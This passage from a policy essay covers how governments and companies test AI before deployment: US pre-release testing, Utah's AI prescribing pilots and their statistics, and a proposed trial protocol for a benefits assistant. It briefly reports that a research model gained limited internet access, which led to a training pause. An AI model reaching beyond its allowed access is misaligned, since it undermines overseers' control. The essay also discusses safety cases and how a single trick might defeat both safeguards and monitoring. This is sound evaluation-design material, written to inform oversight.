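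Some companies release models in stages. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. Those organisations were to use it to secure their software. An outside review by Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it reviews a model before staff can use it and again before release. It also paused training of its most capable models for eleven days that autumn, after a research model gained limited internet access. Companies sometimes stop for safety reasons, but they set the tests themselves and lose money if a model fails.

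| Trial | Who pays | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK assistant | UK government | UK government, with Anthropic as its partner |
| National AI tutoring programme | UK government | UK government |
| Security scan of 18 departments | UK government | UK government |
| American tests before release | US government, for its own testing | Companies volunteer, but officials have forced a withdrawal |
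| Mythos Preview (private comparison) | Private companies | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's reviews (private comparison) | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| AI acne prescriptions in Utah (state-permitted comparison) | Nolla Health and its patients | Nolla Health, though the state can end it |

### A power to stop without a published test

President Trump set up the American scheme on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other "trusted partners". The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement or duty to seek approval.

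Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, out of public use. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also recounts how OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials approved a broad release in July. The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, concluded that the scheme was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same view in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

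The White House finalised its voluntary AI testing framework in August but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reports that the White House later declined to give key documents to a non-profit group, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit.

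British evaluators of chest X-ray software published their measurements, but nobody had a duty to act on them. American officials, by contrast, can stop a model, but outsiders don't know which result would make them do so. Keeping the exact tests secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to pass them. The government could still publish the kinds of harm it tests for, who decides, and whether each model passed. Published rules would also protect companies. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use secret approvals to favour one developer over another.

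A model could pass even a good test of hacking ability and still give a patient the wrong dose, because the test would cover only one kind of danger.

### Utah's acne pilot

A pilot in Utah comes closer to a test that could fail. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that its AI would issue initial prescriptions for acne after a questionnaire and a face scan. Patients pay from $4.99 a month and the state pays nothing, but it has relaxed its licensing rules for 12 months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla to the service it described and bars it from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm.

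The pilot has three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Two doctors must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The next stage runs up to 500 patients; the AI prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a doctor checks a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a human.

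To advance, Nolla must treat enough patients, reach 95% agreement with the doctors, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the AI must not miss any "hard stop", a rule that requires it to refuse a case or pass the case to a human, for example because the patient is pregnant. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to having doctors review every prescription. The state can also end the pilot at any time. The pilot therefore has stages that depend on results, a stopping rule and a stopping authority.

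The numbers of patients are less reassuring. By the rule of three, if none of 100 patients suffers a serious harm, the true harm rate could still be as high as 3%. With 500 patients it could be 0.6%, and getting the limit down to 0.5% would take about 600. Two doctors also protect the first 100 patients, much as a safety driver protected passengers on Scotland's driverless buses. If the second stage ends at the 500th patient, only 400 will have received prescriptions straight from the AI, so the upper bound would be 0.75% even if none of them were seriously harmed. That may be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin, but it would be a poor standard for heart medicine.

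The agreement target is weaker than it sounds, because even if doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be as low as about 90%. It also counts a disagreement over the strength of a cream the same as one over a prescription that could injure someone. The hard-stop rule partly fixes this, but only patients who should trigger a stop can test it. If there are ten such patients and the AI stops for all of them, it might still miss up to 26% of similar cases. Several hundred invented patients would provide a much better test and put nobody at risk.

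The last stage has a similar weakness. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 people in a month and gives ten of them a dangerous prescription. A 10% sample would miss all ten about a third of the time. Reviewing side effects would help if the patients reported them.

### What the earlier Utah pilot found

Utah has supervised one such company, Doctronic, in an older pilot. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has handled renewals of existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Doctors were to review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

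TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors mostly agreed with the AI in five months of results. A summary reposted by Human Progress puts agreement at 97% of the renewals the AI recommended, but this counts a case as agreement if at least one of two doctors approved. If the doctors judged independently, each could reject 17% of the renewals and the figure would still be 97%. The real rejection rate is likely to be lower, because doctors probably doubt many of the same cases. Slides by the State of Utah include a more useful finding, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

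ACP, an association of American physicians, objects that agreement rates alone don't show that a tool is safe to work independently. Doctors and AI could agree on a prescription renewal that later harms the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly counts of accepted, denied and reviewed requests, so the state has the denominators it needs to calculate rates of harm. But Doctronic has to report only the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of. If a patient goes to hospital and the company never finds out, the harm won't appear in its reports.

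About three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and doctors still had to authorise every prescription renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also acknowledges in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet, which is unusually frank for an official update on a prominent pilot.

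The state also changed the test while the pilot was running. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total to leave the first phase, but now needs 250 in each group of medicines. With ten groups of equal size, the old rule would have required only 25 prescriptions in each, enough to rule out a harm rate above about 11%. The new rule lowers that limit to 1.2%. But officials could also loosen a rule during a pilot, so they should publish the date and reason for each change.

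It is less clear whether the people who can stop these pilots are independent enough. Utah's AI office must both protect the public and foster innovation. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* says the intent was to gather data to "prove out the concept" and present it to legislators. The state's professional licensing division must also sign each agreement, which is a real check. But the medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the board asked the state to suspend the pilot, and that the AI office replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. The Utah Department of Commerce told the board it wanted to give members a larger role in vetting and oversight, and they now regularly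 discuss proposals with the AI office.

### A protocol for a public service

Suppose a department wants to use a frontier model to answer the public's questions about benefits. It could set up the trial in eight steps.

1. Register the question. Before anyone uses the assistant, the department publishes a dated plan that asks whether it gives dangerous advice more often than trained staff do. The plan also says which decision the answer will settle, and when.

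2. Name the harms. A dangerous answer might tell someone that they can't appeal when they can, or give the wrong deadline. The department writes examples of each harm so that two markers would usually classify an answer the same way. Bad grammar and missing links go in a separate count.

3. Set the threshold. The department decides that no more than 0.5% of answers may be dangerous. It could require 600 answers with no dangerous ones, but a good assistant that errs once in 1,000 answers would fail that test 45% of the time. If it checks 1,260 answers and allows up to two dangerous ones, the same assistant would fail only about 13% of the time, and the limit would be just as strict.

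4. Hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator starts before the trial does, gets the same fee whatever the result and may publish without permission. Its experts mark a mixture of answers from staff and the assistant, without knowing which is which.

5. Count every use. The log shows how many questions people asked, how many the assistant refused and which version of the model replied. The evaluator also contacts a sample of users a few months later, because someone may not discover that they missed a deadline until a payment stops.

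6. Give somebody the duty to stop it. This person should work outside the project team and have no stake in the supplier's success. If a third dangerous answer turns up, they must switch the assistant off within a day, and only they can allow it to restart. EU law gives national authorities a comparable power to suspend outside tests of high-risk AI.

7. Publish the outcome on a date fixed in advance. The report gives the dangerous answers, the total checked, the decision and the name of whoever made it. The department publishes it even if the trial ends early.

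8. Pay for a way out. The contract lets the department leave without a penalty, and the budget keeps enough staff to answer the questions themselves.

Officials are most likely to neglect the last step, because a project that succeeds never needs it. Utah's rule, for example, is to return to full human review. If Nolla were issuing 5,000 prescriptions a month and two doctors each spent five minutes checking every one, that review would suddenly require more than 800 hours of doctors' time a month. Without those doctors, the state would have to either let a dangerous service continue or shut it down.

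### When the model changes during the trial

A frontier model's supplier may replace the whole model within months, a bigger change than the software updates that a bus or a mammogram reader can receive. The department's 1,260 answers would then describe a model that nobody uses any more. If the change comes during the trial, the department can't complete the test by adding 560 answers from the new model to 700 from the old one.

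Re-testing after each update solves part of the problem. The evaluator can keep a bank of difficult questions and test every new version on them before release. Some of the questions must stay secret, and the evaluator should replace them regularly. The contract also has to let the department keep the old version until the new one passes. Re-testing is good at catching known faults that return, but it won't catch a harm that nobody wrote a question about or show how people react to a more persuasive model.

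In an adaptive trial, the organisers plan in advance how results may change the trial. The department might offer the assistant to 1% of callers, then to 5% if it stays within the limit, and return to 1% if a new version does worse. Utah's stages already work roughly like this.

The rules must account for repeated looks at the data. If researchers check their results five times and apply the usual 5% standard each time, they have about a 14% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. An adaptive design sets a stricter standard for each look to keep the total chance of such an error at 5%. It can save time and protect users, but it can't produce evidence about rare harms from a few hundred cases, and it covers only the changes its organisers foresaw.

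### One model with many uses

An AI that reads mammograms does one job, so a trial like MASAI can test that job thoroughly. A general assistant such as Copilot has many uses, so departments need to approve them one at a time. Utah's agreement takes this approach by letting Nolla use the relaxed rules only for services in its proposal.

This works less well when the public chooses the questions. People will ask a benefits assistant about eviction, immigration or suicidal thoughts, whatever its official purpose. The trial should therefore include such questions and measure whether the assistant refers people to suitable help.

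### Harms too rare to observe

The worst harms from a frontier model would be too rare for any pilot to measure, and waiting for one to happen would be an unacceptable way to learn the rate. A model that finds security flaws can help a hospital repair them, but the Brennan Center notes that attackers could use the same ability to shut hospitals down or freeze payment networks. By the rule of three, a pilot would need 30 million uses without such an attack to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than one in ten million.

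Evaluators can instead measure whether the model can help with an attack, and try to defeat its safeguards themselves. Developers can then combine the results in a safety case, like the one CAVForth's engineers wrote for their buses. The developers might argue that the model can't carry out the attack, that its safeguards block attempts, or that monitoring would catch an attacker in time. OpenAI has started requiring safety cases for its own models.

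A safety case can understate risk if it assumes that its defences fail independently. Suppose the safeguards miss one attack in 100 and the monitoring also misses one in 100. If the two fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. But a trick that works on one may also work on the other, and then as many as one in 100 could get past both. Evaluators therefore have to attack the whole system rather than each part in turn.

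A safety case is an argument, and its authors may have overlooked a danger. They should submit it to an independent auditor who can block the deployment, and state in advance which discovery would prove them wrong, such as an outsider defeating the safeguards within a week. The stopping authority would then have a rule it could apply without waiting for an attack.

### Users who adapt

People also change how they use a tool. A doctor who knows that the state is watching the first 100 prescriptions will probably check them carefully. After a year of mostly correct ones, the same doctor may approve them with only a glance. Patients adapt too, and a patient who learns that one answer blocks a prescription may give a different answer next time. In the Doctronic pilot, outside testers who tried to mislead the system found potential vulnerabilities, although the state thought the safeguards made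 harm to typical users unlikely.

An eight-week stage can't show how staff will behave after a year. The evaluator could plant the same number of mistakes in the first month and the twelfth, and compare how many the staff catch. If they catch fewer in the twelfth, the department can reduce each person's workload or withdraw the tool, even if the model is as accurate as before.

### The cost of waiting

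Many people in the industry would object that this is too slow. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that the loudest public complaint about a draft of the American order was that it would slow US developers in a race with China. The draft gave the government 90 days with a model, which was cut to 30 in the version the president signed. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a senior official had also suggested approving models the way regulators approve medicines, but people in industry and the White House resisted the idea.

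The objection holds for trials as slow as MASAI, which would delay any benefits by years. Independent evaluators and spare staff also cost money that a small council may not have.

But the benefits trial described above would be fairly quick. If an expert needs ten minutes to mark an answer, 1,260 answers would take 210 hours, or about a week for six people. The number is realistic, since the Government Digital Service checked about as many for GOV.UK Chat. Marking the same number of staff answers for comparison would double the work. Following up users would take longer, but the department could do this while the assistant served a small share of callers.

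Such a trial also doesn't delay the model itself, because the developer can sell it to other customers while the department tests one use. A benefits office isn't competing with its Chinese counterpart, and its callers lose little if they wait a few more weeks for an AI assistant.

The argument about speed is much stronger for security tools, since each month without the tool leaves flaws open to attackers. Giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, can provide much of the benefit while tests continue. Officials should also estimate the harm from waiting. In the earlier value-of-information example, a perfect pilot was worth 6 units, so the government should deploy without the pilot if waiting would lose more than that. A funded exit plan makes a mistaken deployment less harmful, because the government can reverse it sooner.

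None of this would stop a developer that wanted to skip government tests. One article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a voluntary scheme can't bind a developer that doesn't want to be bound, and another says that compulsory approval would need a basis in law. Departments have more control over what they buy, and could refuse to pay for wider use until the assistant has passed a test that they published before the trial began.
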